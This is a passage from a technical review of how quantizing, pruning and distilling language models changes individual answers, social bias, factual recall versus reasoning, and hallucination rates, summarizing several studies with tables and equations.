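In language models, as in the ImageNet networks, many individual answers can change while average accuracy stays stable. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared 16-bit models with quantized versions on multiple-choice and similar tests, counting a "flip" whenever an answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Accuracy usually changed by no more than 2%, but 5% to 13.6% of the answers flipped, except in one 8-bit GPTQ version, which had hardly any flips. Pruning with Wanda also caused steadily more flips as sparsity rose, while accuracy barely changed.

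Quantization corrects nearly as many answers as it spoils because a model's wrong answers tend to have narrower margins than its right ones. The margin is the difference in probability between the model's most probable answer and the runner-up. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 2 70B had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Rounding shifts the probabilities slightly, and a small shift is more likely to change the answer when the margin is narrow. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the model's correct answers and 13.2% of its incorrect ones.

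Suppose a model with those rates gets 60 out of 100 four-choice questions right. Quantization changes about 3 of the 60 right answers and 5 of the 40 wrong ones. If a third of the changed wrong answers become right, the model loses about 3 correct answers and gains nearly 2. Accuracy falls by only about 1 point, although nearly 5 answers have switched between right and wrong.

Perplexity can hide changes in the same way, because higher probabilities for some tokens offset lower ones for others. Even so, a flipped answer is weak evidence that a model has lost knowledge, since the model may have been close to guessing before quantization. Some answers can also flip when the model is restarted, run on different software or given the same inputs in different groups. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work that counts only the flips beyond this background level.

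*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) summarizes a study by Proskurina and colleagues in which 4-bit GPTQ quantization lowered the probability that models gave to the correct answer, mostly on questions where that probability was already low.

### Changes in social bias

In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested ten models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, each quantized in five ways, on 13 sets of questions about social bias. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased where the average bias score didn't change significantly. The 21% figure comes from open-ended conversations that another language model judged, so it includes some judging errors. On two sets with fixed answers, 13% to 14% of responses switched.

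Quantization was much more likely to change a model's uncertain responses than its confident ones. On most question sets, it changed 10% to 20% of the most uncertain responses and less than 2% of the most confident. Hua and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to be less certain before quantizing it, and more of its responses then changed. This suggests that uncertainty helps cause the changes, though the fine-tuning may have had other effects.

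Quantizing to 8 bits significantly changed about 2% of the average bias scores, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

Quantization both raised and lowered the number of biased responses, and the changes weren't concentrated in rare groups. In one quantized model, biased responses about short people fell by 14.1%, and in another, biased responses about men rose by 18.6%. Across all the models, the changes for these groups were only −1.1% and +1.6%. The larger figures are the extremes among many combinations of model and group, so chance probably contributed to them.

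Pruning can shift bias in a consistent direction, at least in one model. Rath and Maliakkal applied random pruning, magnitude pruning and Wanda to three language models. They asked the models questions that the accompanying text didn't settle, such as which of two people is bad with technology. Of the three options, "unknown" was always correct and one of the others fitted a stereotype, so random guessing would pick the stereotyped option a third of the time.

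| Model, pruned with Wanda | Perplexity: unpruned, 50%, 70% | Stereotyped answers: unpruned, 50%, 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.9, 13.1, 67.7 | 6.5%, 6.5%, 33.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.4, 4.5, 7.1 | 28.2%, 51.9%, 40.5% |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 4.4, 5.7, 19.4 | 14.9%, 14.4%, 38.1% |

When Mistral was pruned to 50% sparsity, its perplexity rose by only 3.5%, but its rate of stereotyped answers nearly doubled, to well above the guessing rate. Before pruning, Mistral answered "unknown" 60.5% of the time, and when it picked a person, the choice fit the stereotype about 71% of the time. If pruning mainly reduced its "unknown" answers, this existing bias would account for much of the increase.

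Rath and Maliakkal conclude that methods like Wanda, which protect perplexity best, erode this kind of caution most. They suggest that Wanda keeps the weights used for ordinary web text and discards those that help a model withhold judgement. Their results support the conclusion only for Mistral. At 50% sparsity, the other two models gave no more stereotyped answers after Wanda pruning than before, and magnitude pruning was much worse for Phi than Wanda was. They also used only one calibration sample, 128 passages of web text, so they didn't test whether adding ambiguous questions to it would help.

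Rath and Maliakkal also report that 47% to 59% of the questions that had never drawn a stereotyped answer before pruning did so at 70% sparsity. Guessing could explain much of this, because they asked each question five times and counted it if any answer fitted the stereotype. Five independent guesses among three options would include at least one stereotyped answer 87% of the time, and a single guess repeated five times would do so 33% of the time. Because of this counting rule, the figure isn't comparable with Hua and colleagues' 21%, although Rath and Maliakkal compare the two to argue that pruning is much riskier than quantization.

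### Rare words and languages

In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) tested whether pruning a language model harms rare words more than common ones. They trained a separate small classifier to identify parts of speech from the pruned model's internal representations. The rarer a word was in the language model's training text, the more pruning reduced the classifier's accuracy on it.

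A word that is rare in one collection of text is usually rare in others, so the classifier had also been trained on few examples of these words and may have been less able to cope with degraded representations of them. The researchers therefore separated words by their frequency in each set of training data. Up to 40% pruning, accuracy hardly changed for words that were common in the classifier's data and fell more for words that were rare in it, regardless of how common they were in the language model's data. Words that were rare in both did distinctly worse only at 70% pruning.

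Much of the apparent effect of rarity therefore came from the test, and the language model's own rare words stood out only under heavy pruning. This comparison is rough because only 66 words were rare for the language model but common for the classifier. The method also reset the remaining weights to their starting values and retrained them after each round of pruning, so the results may not apply to models pruned without retraining.

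Languages with little training text face an additional risk from calibration. If the calibration sample is mostly English, weights that matter mainly for Swahili will get low scores even if Swahili was common in training. These languages also tend to start with lower accuracy. A larger loss in one of them would harm its speakers, but it wouldn't show that rarity caused the loss.

### Rarity, difficulty, label noise or low confidence?

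The other three explanations can all work through low confidence. A model may be unsure about an input because it has seen few like it, because the input is hard, or because similar training examples had contradictory labels. In each case the margin is narrow, so a small change to the weights can change the prediction. If rarity works only by lowering confidence, a rare input should be as safe as a common one that the model is equally sure about.

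The evidence that low confidence is the immediate cause of changed answers is fairly strong. Confidence predicted which answers changed in tests by Dutta and colleagues and by Hua and colleagues, and Hua and colleagues also manipulated confidence. Iofinova and colleagues found that the images whose labels changed after pruning were mostly ones the unpruned network had been unsure about. When they replaced a 99.5% sparse network's answers on the most uncertain 5% of images with human labels, its bias fell by 23%.

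Rarity may have an additional effect. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) used a regression to separate several influences on pruned image networks' accuracy on each class. Classes that had fewer examples or were more complex ended with lower accuracy, even after controlling for sparsity and the class's accuracy before pruning. This is better evidence for a separate effect of rarity than the raw comparisons between groups, but margins could still explain some of the difference, because two classes with the same accuracy can differ in how many of their examples have narrow margins.

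Changing the training data tests more directly whether classes suffer because they have few examples. In *Robustness in Compressed Neural Networks for Object Detection* (2021), rebalancing the data raised a pruned network's score on trains from 0.10 to 0.18 and on buses from 0.43 to 0.48, while some other classes barely changed. Scarcity therefore seems to explain part of the damage for some classes but not for others.

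According to *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), Good and colleagues proved that pruning affects accuracy unevenly across classes even when the classes are the same size. In the paper's own experiments, on small networks that detect computer intrusions, most of the uneven damage came from a method that pruned each layer separately, including the small input layer, and a different method could avoid it.

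Label noise is the hardest to separate from rarity, because a network is unsure about both mislabelled and unusual examples. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) built image datasets in which 20% of the examples were atypical and another 20% had shuffled labels. By the end of ordinary training, the two kinds could not be distinguished by the network's confidence. When they added flipped, cropped or otherwise altered copies of the images, confidence rose for the atypical examples and stayed low for most of the mislabelled ones. They didn't prune these networks, but doing so would show whether pruning removes knowledge of unusual cases or mostly undoes memorization of wrong labels.

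## Do facts or reasoning go first?

Neither facts nor reasoning always goes first. Pruned language models tend to lose rare facts and long, exact calculations early, long before they lose simple logic and the ability to use information in the prompt. Two studies seem to contradict each other, partly because they count different tasks as knowledge and reasoning.

### Two conflicting results

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, pruned six models with up to 33 billion parameters, without retraining them. They chose tasks that depend on stored facts to different degrees. For closed-book questions, such as who wrote a certain novel, the model had to recall the answer. Open-book questions came with a passage that contained the answer. In a third test, the passage gave a made-up answer that contradicted the real one, and only the made-up answer counted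 as correct. In the last test, the models had to learn a randomly generated rule from 32 short lists of numbers, each labeled according to the rule, and then label a new list.

The models wrote their own answers, which had to match the correct ones exactly. For each task, the researchers found the highest sparsity at which average accuracy across four of the models stayed within 5% of its original value:

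| Task | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|
| Closed-book questions (two sets) | 30% and 40% |
| Open-book questions (two sets) | 50% and 60% |
| Passage contradicts the real answer | 70% |
| Learning a rule from examples (three kinds of rule) | 60% to 70% |

Heavy pruning still did little damage to rule learning when Jin and colleagues lengthened the lists until the task was almost impossible even for unpruned models. This suggests the rule-learning tasks didn't survive simply because they were easy. Jin and colleagues also compared separately trained models of different sizes. Going from 30 billion parameters to 13 billion lowered closed-book accuracy by more than 5%, but a 6.7-billion-parameter model stayed within 5% on open-book questions. They suggest that every independent fact needs its own space, while one small set of weights may be enough to learn from examples in any task.

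Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) found the opposite in *UNICOMP*, which compared pruned, quantized and distilled models on more than 40 datasets. For each test of ability, they divided the shrunken model's accuracy by the original model's, then averaged the ratios. Their knowledge score covers five multiple-choice tests, including MMLU. Their reasoning score covers GSM8K (school word problems), MATH-500 (competition problems) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions with four options).

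| Version | Llama-3.1-8B: knowledge kept | Reasoning kept | Qwen-2.5-7B: knowledge kept | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% pruned, Wanda | 84% | 40% | 90% | 79% |
| 50% pruned, SparseGPT | 86% | 48% | 93% | 76% |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 100% | 81% | 99% | 99% |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 100% | 87% | 99% | 95% |

Pruning reduced Llama's reasoning score by more than half and Qwen's by less than a quarter. Distillation widened the gap between knowledge and reasoning in Qwen. A distilled version with 43% fewer parameters kept 92% of the knowledge score but 57% of the reasoning score.

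### What the knowledge score contains

Guessing gets about a quarter of four-choice questions right, which inflates the knowledge score. After the pruning method Wanda removed two of every four neighbouring weights from one version of Llama, the model scored 27.6% on MMLU, barely better than guessing, but its knowledge score was 61%.

We can correct for this by subtracting the guessing rate from both accuracies before dividing. For Llama with half its weights removed by Wanda, this gives:

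| Test | Unpruned | Pruned | Kept, above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 61.4% | 40.6% | 43% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 53.5% | 45.0% | 70% |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 77.7% | 68.2% | 82% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 79.1% | 68.2% | 80% |
| PIQA (everyday physical knowledge) | 80.7% | 76.0% | 85% |
| GSM8K | 76.8% | 19.5% | 25% |
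| MATH-500 | 30.2% | 7.6% | 25% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.3% | 23.3% | none |

GPQA-Diamond is of little use here because it has only 198 questions and the unpruned model did not score far above guessing. The pruned model kept 25% on the other two reasoning tests, compared with an average of 72% on the five knowledge tests, so guessing doesn't explain the gap.

But the score above guessing fell by more than half on MMLU, the test that depends most on specialized facts. The knowledge score looks high mainly because the other four tests cover common sense and basic science. The Llama results therefore support Jin and colleagues' finding that removing half of a model's weights seriously damages its factual knowledge. They also show that arithmetic suffers even more, which Jin and colleagues didn't test.

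The same correction changes the result for Qwen. After pruning with Wanda, it kept 90% of its above-chance MMLU score and 87% of its GSM8K score, so it lost about as much factual knowledge as school arithmetic. Only its score on MATH-500, which has harder problems, dropped much further, to 56% of the original.

### Recognizing an answer and producing it

The two studies also used different answer formats. The multiple-choice tests count the option with the highest probability under the model as its answer, so the model never has to generate one. Choosing among four options requires at most 2 bits of information, so a model that has lost half its information about a fact may still choose correctly.

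Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, gave Qwen3-8B the same questions in both formats, before and after using Wanda to remove half its weights. They tested it in nine languages because the same pruning damages some languages far more than others. When the model had to write the answer, accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points in English but by 21.3 in Swahili.

They then looked at questions that the original model had answered correctly in both formats. After pruning, the model could still pick the right option but could no longer write the answer for 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. The pattern also appeared in two other model families and remained when the wrong options closely resembled the right one.

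A pruned model can therefore give a wrong answer for two reasons. The information may be erased from the weights, or it may be demoted, meaning the model still gives the right answer a fairly high probability but ranks another answer above it. *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?* (2023) proposed a similar distinction and a way to test it: better prompts can help a model reach information it still holds, but replacing lost information requires changing the weights.

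In most of the failures that Wen and colleagues studied, pruning seems to have made the right answer less probable without removing it from the model. When the pruned model could pick the right answer but not write it, the first token of that answer typically ranked third or fourth among more than 150,000 possible tokens. Across all nine languages, pruning lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model always wrote its most probable next token. But when the researchers sampled ten answers per question, the share of questions with at least one correct answer fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Adding one worked example to the prompt reduced the loss from pruning in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5.

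The experiment shows that pruned models can fail to produce an answer they could still identify, but not that they still store facts they fail to recall. Every question came with a passage that contained the answer, so the model could find it by reading, and ten attempts might include the right phrase partly by chance.

Some failures may also reflect a loss of precision. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century". Wen and colleagues count the second answer as wrong, although it is only vaguer than the first.

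In some cases the information does seem to have been erased. The smaller Qwen3 models lost at least as much accuracy in multiple choice as in written answers, so offering them the right answer didn't help. In Bengali and Telugu, ten attempts recovered only 12% of the pruned model's failures, compared with 59% in Swahili. Many of the Telugu failures probably existed before pruning, since the original model answered only about a quarter of those questions correctly even with an example. The two tests for demotion gave conflicting results in Bengali, where the pruned model often recognized the right answer but rarely produced it in ten attempts.

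Demotion affects more than short answers. *ACE-Compression* (2026) tested shrunken models on writing computer programs. Pruning made the models' first attempts less likely to work, but they recovered some of the lost solutions when given up to 100 attempts.

A pruned model may also fail because it no longer responds properly to the prompt. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, studied structural pruning, which removes whole components instead of single weights. Instruction following collapsed well before knowledge or reasoning, and they think much of the apparent loss of knowledge was a failure to respond coherently. Instruction following may not go first under other kinds of pruning. When von Rad and colleagues used Wanda to remove single weights from Llama, the model kept 73% of its instruction-following score, a larger share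 than it kept of its reasoning score. However, the test had just 300 prompts, which leaves a wide margin of error.

### Small errors in long answers

Reasoning scores can fall further than knowledge scores even if limited capacity harms each reasoning step no more than it harms recall of a fact. Suppose a GSM8K problem takes five steps, the model gets each step right with probability $p$, and any mistake makes the answer wrong. The chance of solving the problem is then $p^5$.

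For unpruned Llama, an accuracy of 76.8% implies that $p$ is about 0.95. After pruning with Wanda, an accuracy of 19.5% implies that $p$ is about 0.72. Each step therefore keeps 76% of its accuracy, close to the 72% that the knowledge tests kept on average. Real errors aren't independent, and some steps are easier than others, but accumulated errors alone could produce most of the gap.

It would also explain the results for 4-bit Llama. With GPTQ, the MMLU score didn't change, but GSM8K fell from 76.8% to 71.6% and the harder MATH-500 fell from 30.2% to 19.8%. Errors too small to change a single choice can still add up over many steps. Jin and colleagues asked only for short answers, which left few steps for errors to add up.

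Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, tested models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. One was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. They pruned it with SparseGPT and gave it four tests: closed-book questions that require several facts (MuSiQue), competition mathematics (AIME), logical deduction (FOLIO) and working out from a timeline when someone was free (Temporal Sequences).

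| Sparsity | Closed-book facts | Competition maths | Logic | Timelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13% | 63% | 79% | 100% |
| 30% | 14% | 63% | 79% | 100% |
| 40% | 6% | 57% | 74% | 99% |
| 50% | 6% | 27% | 71% | 97% |
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 65% | 96% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 16% |

Facts dropped first, then competition mathematics, and the two easier kinds of reasoning lasted much longer. The order of the first two is uncertain because each figure comes from a single run, with only 100 factual questions and 30 mathematics problems. When Zhang and colleagues averaged three runs at 50% sparsity, the model had lost half its score on facts but almost two-thirds on mathematics. Each factual question also combines several facts, so errors can accumulate there too.

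Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of weights matters more for knowledge than for reasoning, and they recommend quantization when a task depends on stored facts. This holds at 4 bits, where the same model kept most of its closed-book score. But 3-bit GPTQ, which also removes no weights, cut that score from 13.3% to 4.7%, while the competition mathematics score fell proportionally less, from 65.6% to 46.7%. The precision of the weights therefore matters for facts too, as Allen-Zhu and Li found.

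Long answers can also fail because they reach the length limit. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), a pruned reasoning model lost 1.9 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on MATH-500 and 14.0 on AIME. The share of AIME answers cut off at the limit rose by 13.1 points, which could account for much of the loss there. On GSM8K, the model wrote about twice as much as before, but its accuracy changed little.

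The number of layers seems to matter too. Von Rad and colleagues tested two distilled versions of Llama, each about half the original size. The one with fewer layers scored 61% on MMLU but only 30% on GSM8K, while the one with narrower layers scored 58% on MMLU and 52% on GSM8K. Fewer layers allow fewer successive calculations for each token, so it makes sense that the arithmetic in GSM8K would suffer more than the recall in MMLU.

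### Calibration data and training

Some of the damage to reasoning comes from the calibration data. SparseGPT and Wanda usually use ordinary web pages, which contain few worked calculations. Von Rad and colleagues replaced them with mathematics problems and school science questions, then pruned Llama with SparseGPT again. Accuracy rose from 37% to 55% on GSM8K and from 48% to 57% on MMLU. The new calibration data came from the training portions of GSM8K and two other benchmarks in the study, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

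Favouring one ability can damage another. With the new sample, pruned Qwen gained 16 points on MATH-500 but lost 4 on HellaSwag. When the researchers used the same sample for AWQ quantization, Qwen lost 25 points on HellaSwag and gained almost nothing in mathematics.

Reasoning models may need different calibration data, because they spend most of their time processing text they have written themselves. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) describes a method that adds the model's own reasoning to the calibration data.

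However, calibration can't explain the difference between multiple-choice and written answers. Wen and colleagues replaced an English calibration sample with a balanced one in nine languages. Accuracy improved in both formats, but the difference between them stayed at about 44 points.

Size and training also affect how much reasoning survives. After Wanda removed half their weights, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters kept 12% of its GSM8K score, while one with 14 billion kept 88%. The ordinary version of Llama-3.1-8B kept 25%, but a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 kept 65%. The version trained to imitate R1 writes longer answers, so longer reasoning isn't always more fragile. Its training may have included more of this kind of calculation, or it may correct some of its own mistakes.

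### Narrowly used weights

Facts and arithmetic may be fragile for the same reason. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya et al., 2025) removed the parts of a model that matter least to its average loss. This method is closer to what an ideal learner would do than Wanda or SparseGPT, which use only each layer's own inputs and outputs.

The method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a particular direction. Average curvature is high for directions the model uses to process many texts. It is close to zero for a direction the model uses for only one memorized passage, even though that direction may matter a lot for that passage.

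To estimate curvature, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each weight matrix $W$, they found the main patterns in its inputs, $v_j$, and in the gradients at its outputs, $u_i$. They call the strengths of these patterns $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$. They then split the matrix into components of size

$$C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j,$$

each with curvature of about $\lambda_i\mu_j$. Near the end of training, removing one component should raise the average loss by roughly

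$$\tfrac12\,\lambda_i\mu_j\,C_{ij}^2.$$

Merullo and colleagues ranked components by $\lambda_i\mu_j$ alone, so their order only approximates a ranking by marginal value. They edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of three late layers of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, keeping the highest-ranked components that together made up 60% of the total curvature and removing the rest.

| Type of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
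|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Open-book questions | 93% to 99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74% to 86% |
| Mathematics | 66% to 74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3% to 16% |

Arithmetic declined slightly more than recall, while logic hardly changed. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its score on a set of difficult mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on computer science questions stayed at about 26%.

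This helps explain the original conflict. The reasoning score that von Rad and colleagues used depends mostly on mathematics, which needs exact calculation as well as logic. If calculation, like recall of many facts, relies on narrowly used weights, a model can fail at mathematics while it still reasons well about information in the prompt.

Merullo and colleagues chose which layers to edit by how well the edit suppressed memorized text, and editing other layers might give a different order of losses. They also edited only MLP layers, which seem to matter more for facts than attention layers do. Jin and colleagues found that removing 60% of the MLP weights reduced closed-book accuracy by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights. But the MLP layers contain about twice as many weights, so some of that difference may come from removing more weights.

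The edit reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy on who runs a company fell by 78%, while accuracy on more common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, barely changed. The ranking by frequency is only approximate, because it comes partly from an earlier model trained on different data. Even so, facts would look more fragile in a test of obscure facts than in a test of well-known ones.

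Languages with less training text also seem to lose more when a model is pruned. Von Rad and colleagues report no consistent extra loss in these languages but didn't correct for guessing. With that correction, Llama pruned with Wanda kept 57% of its score on a multilingual version of MMLU in ten widely used languages and 30% in five with less text. The difference was smaller in Qwen, at 86% and 78%, and it disappeared in the 4-bit models.

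### The most defensible order

For a model that someone prunes by removing single weights, without retraining and with ordinary web text as the calibration data, the evidence supports roughly this order:

1. Rare facts that the model must recall unaided, and difficult mathematics with many steps, go first. Memorized passages probably belong here too, but that evidence comes only from the curvature edit.
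2. Specialized academic knowledge and school arithmetic come next. Arithmetic fell further in Llama-3.1-8B, and the two fell about equally in Qwen-2.5-7B.
3. Common facts and common sense last longer, especially when the model only has to choose among options.
4. Simple logic, reading an answer from the prompt and learning a simple rule from examples go last, and often survive the removal of half the weights or more.

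The last group is the most certain, because three studies using different methods support it. This finding applies mainly to English and to models with at least several billion parameters. In Swahili, even reading an answer from a passage became much less reliable at 50% sparsity. The order within the first group is unclear, because the best direct comparison used very few questions.

Other ways of shrinking a model change the order in which it loses abilities. Quantization to 4 bits barely affects factual recall and harms difficult mathematics first, but at 3 bits a model can lose most of its harder facts. Structural pruning may damage instruction following before anything else. Including worked mathematics in the calibration sample can preserve arithmetic, but it sometimes weakens common sense.

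## Does limited memory make a model less truthful?

Limited memory can make a model less truthful, because a model that lacks a fact often gives a false answer instead of abstaining. But training also affects whether a model abstains, and large models often fail to produce facts they have stored.

### What a model says when it lacks a fact

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call a plausible, confident falsehood like this a hallucination.

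In pretraining text, a sentence that begins with someone's name and "was born on" nearly always continues with a date. A model with limited capacity learns this pattern long before it learns the dates, so it produces a date for everyone. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* points to the same failure in Pan and colleagues' experiments with imaginary people. When people appeared too rarely for the 7.2-million-parameter model to learn about them, it wrote grammatical profiles of them with the wrong details.

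Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns none. Developers who tune models to score well on these tests therefore reward guessing.

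### Facts never seen and facts stored badly

Some false answers would occur even with unlimited memory. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect a freshly pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts seen exactly once is a good estimate of how often a new question will be about a fact missing from the data.

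Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, added limited memory to the calculation. Suppose each question has $K$ possible answers, all equally likely, and the answers follow no pattern. A model sees the answers to a share $s$ of the questions and can store $r$ bits for each answer it has seen. Its error rate over all the questions is then at least

$$s\,\delta^{*}(r) + (1-s)\,\frac{K-1}{K}.$$

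The second term covers questions the model never saw, where it can only guess. The first covers facts it saw but may have stored too coarsely. The function $\delta^{*}(r)$ is the lowest error rate that any method can reach with $r$ bits per fact, and it comes from the rate-distortion function

$$R_K(D) = \log_2 K - h_2(D) - D\log_2(K-1).$$

Here $D$ is the share of answers that are wrong, and $h_2(D)$ is the number of bits per answer needed to record which ones are wrong. Perfect recall takes $\log_2 K$ bits per answer. Tolerating some errors saves the bits needed to identify them and the bits needed to correct them.

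With ten possible answers, perfect recall takes 3.32 bits per fact. Suppose the model has half that, 1.66 bits. Solving the equation gives a minimum error rate of about 26%. Simpler ways of using the same memory do much worse:

| Use of about 1.66 bits per fact | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Ideal code | 26% |
| Store half the facts perfectly and guess the rest | 45% |
| Narrow every fact to three or four answers and guess among them | 70% |

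The ideal code encodes many facts together. It uses a limited set of answer sheets, each covering all the facts, and stores the number of the sheet with the most correct answers. A trained network may never learn such a code, and the training loss doesn't push it toward one, since all three methods can reach nearly the same loss.

The code with the fewest errors works poorly for a model that may abstain, because it doesn't mark which 26% of the answers are wrong. A model that instead stored half the facts perfectly could answer questions about those facts and decline the rest, without making any errors.

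Seeing more facts doesn't necessarily make a model with limited memory less accurate overall. In one of Wang and colleagues' calculations, a model has 160 bits of memory and must answer 5,000 questions. If it sees 50 facts, it can recall nearly all of them, and its error rate over all the questions is 89.1%. If it sees 500 facts and spreads its memory over all of them, it gets 65% of those 500 wrong, but its overall error rate falls slightly, to 87.5%. Real networks could do worse because of interference.

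### Teaching a model random facts

Wang and colleagues tested these ideas by teaching Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, random pairings of an invented name with a digit from 0 to 9. They trained only a LoRA adapter, whose rank determines how many weights it adds. Guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

| Facts taught | Errors at rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
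| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

Errors rose with the number of facts, and higher-rank adapters handled more facts. The bound predicts this pattern, but it's doubtful that the adapters were full. Wang and colleagues describe rank as only a stand-in for memory, because the choice of layers, the training procedure and the model's design also affect how much an adapter stores.

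The rank-4 adapter probably had enough memory to store the facts. Based on Qwen3-8B's published dimensions, it has about 3 million weights. At 2 bits per weight, the low end of what Tan and colleagues measured in their adapters, it could hold about 6 million bits. The 28,672 digits contain only about 95,000 bits, and the names probably don't take up 60 times as much. Too little training is a likelier explanation than too little memory, since each fact appeared only about 20 times in training. The larger adapters may have learned faster.

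A 32-billion-parameter model that had learned 512 facts got 3.5% of questions wrong when they were asked directly and 15.2% wrong when they were rephrased, so some of the errors were failures to retrieve a stored fact. Errors were also less common when the answers were related. The error rate on 8,192 questions was 44.7% when each had an independent answer, but 9.1% when the answers followed from about 820 underlying facts.

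### Telling facts from falsehoods

The bound assumes that a model can identify, without using any memory, which questions it has seen the answers to. This assumption favors the model, because recording which 50 of 5,000 questions it has seen would take about 400 bits, far more than the 160 bits available for the answers. A model needs something like this record to answer the questions whose answers it has stored and decline the rest.

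*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* treats this as a storage problem. Take a huge collection of plausible statements, such as every pairing of a person with a date, of which only a tiny share are true. No pattern distinguishes the true ones. For each statement, the model gives a confidence between 0 and 1 that it is true. The paper's main theorem gives the minimum memory for each fact:

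$$\text{bits per fact} = \mathrm{KL}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N),$$

where $\mu_K$ is the distribution of confidence over facts and $\mu_N$ is the distribution over falsehoods. The KL divergence measures how far the first distribution departs from the second. It is zero if facts and falsehoods get the same scores, and infinite if facts get a score that no falsehood ever gets.

Suppose we have a long numbered list of random rules, each of which accepts one statement in 1,024. To store a set of facts, we search for a rule that accepts all of them and write down its number. A rule has a 1-in-1,024 chance of accepting any given fact, so with $n$ facts we must try about $1024^n$ rules, and the number of the rule we find takes about $10n$ bits to write. Storing the rule therefore takes about 10 bits per fact, and the rule accepts every fact but also one in every 1,024 falsehoods.

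The paper then finds the best confidence scores for a model judged by log loss, the kind of loss used in training. Every fact gets the same high confidence, and most falsehoods get zero, but a fraction $q$ of falsehoods get the same confidence as the facts. This requires $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of memory per fact.

A model saves memory on a falsehood only if it doesn't have to distinguish it from a fact, which means giving it a score that facts also get. Any other nonzero score adds to the loss without saving memory, so the falsehood may as well get zero. Giving doubtful statements a middling score therefore helps only if facts also get that score.

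Each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays. With 10 bits per fact, a model has about a 30% chance of confidently accepting at least one of them for a person it has no information about. With 15 bits the chance is about 1%, and with 5 bits it is close to certain. Picking out one date in 365 takes about 8.5 bits, but with that many bits the model would still accept about one wrong date per person.

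As predicted, small transformers trained to recognize 15,145 random strings of letters gave some strings outside the set the same high confidence as those in it. Judging by its scores, the model with one parameter per string stored about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for its error rates. Qwen3.5-2B, fine-tuned on 10,000 random ID numbers or real book numbers, came within 14% to 22% of the minimum.

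The models in these tests were trained on labelled facts and falsehoods. Ordinary pretraining uses mostly unlabelled text, so it does less to train a model to reject falsehoods. The theorem also covers only facts that follow no pattern. It explains why a perfectly trained model with limited memory could still hallucinate about phone numbers or obscure citations, but not how often real models do.

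### What abstaining or looking facts up would change

A model that abstains can make fewer false statements, but it leaves out some facts. Under the same theorem, a model with 5 bits per fact that accepts every fact must also accept about 3% of falsehoods. If it may reject half the facts, it can accept as few as about 0.02% of falsehoods. Making the cut-off stricter after training can't always achieve this, because in a model with the optimal scores described above, any cut-off that rejects the confident falsehoods also rejects every fact.

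When a model looks facts up, the memory limit no longer applies because the facts don't have to fit in its weights. The remaining errors come from finding the wrong source or misreading the right one.

Real models can often abstain better than they do. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with passages that lacked the necessary information. The models leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, although their internal activity often distinguished these from the answerable ones.

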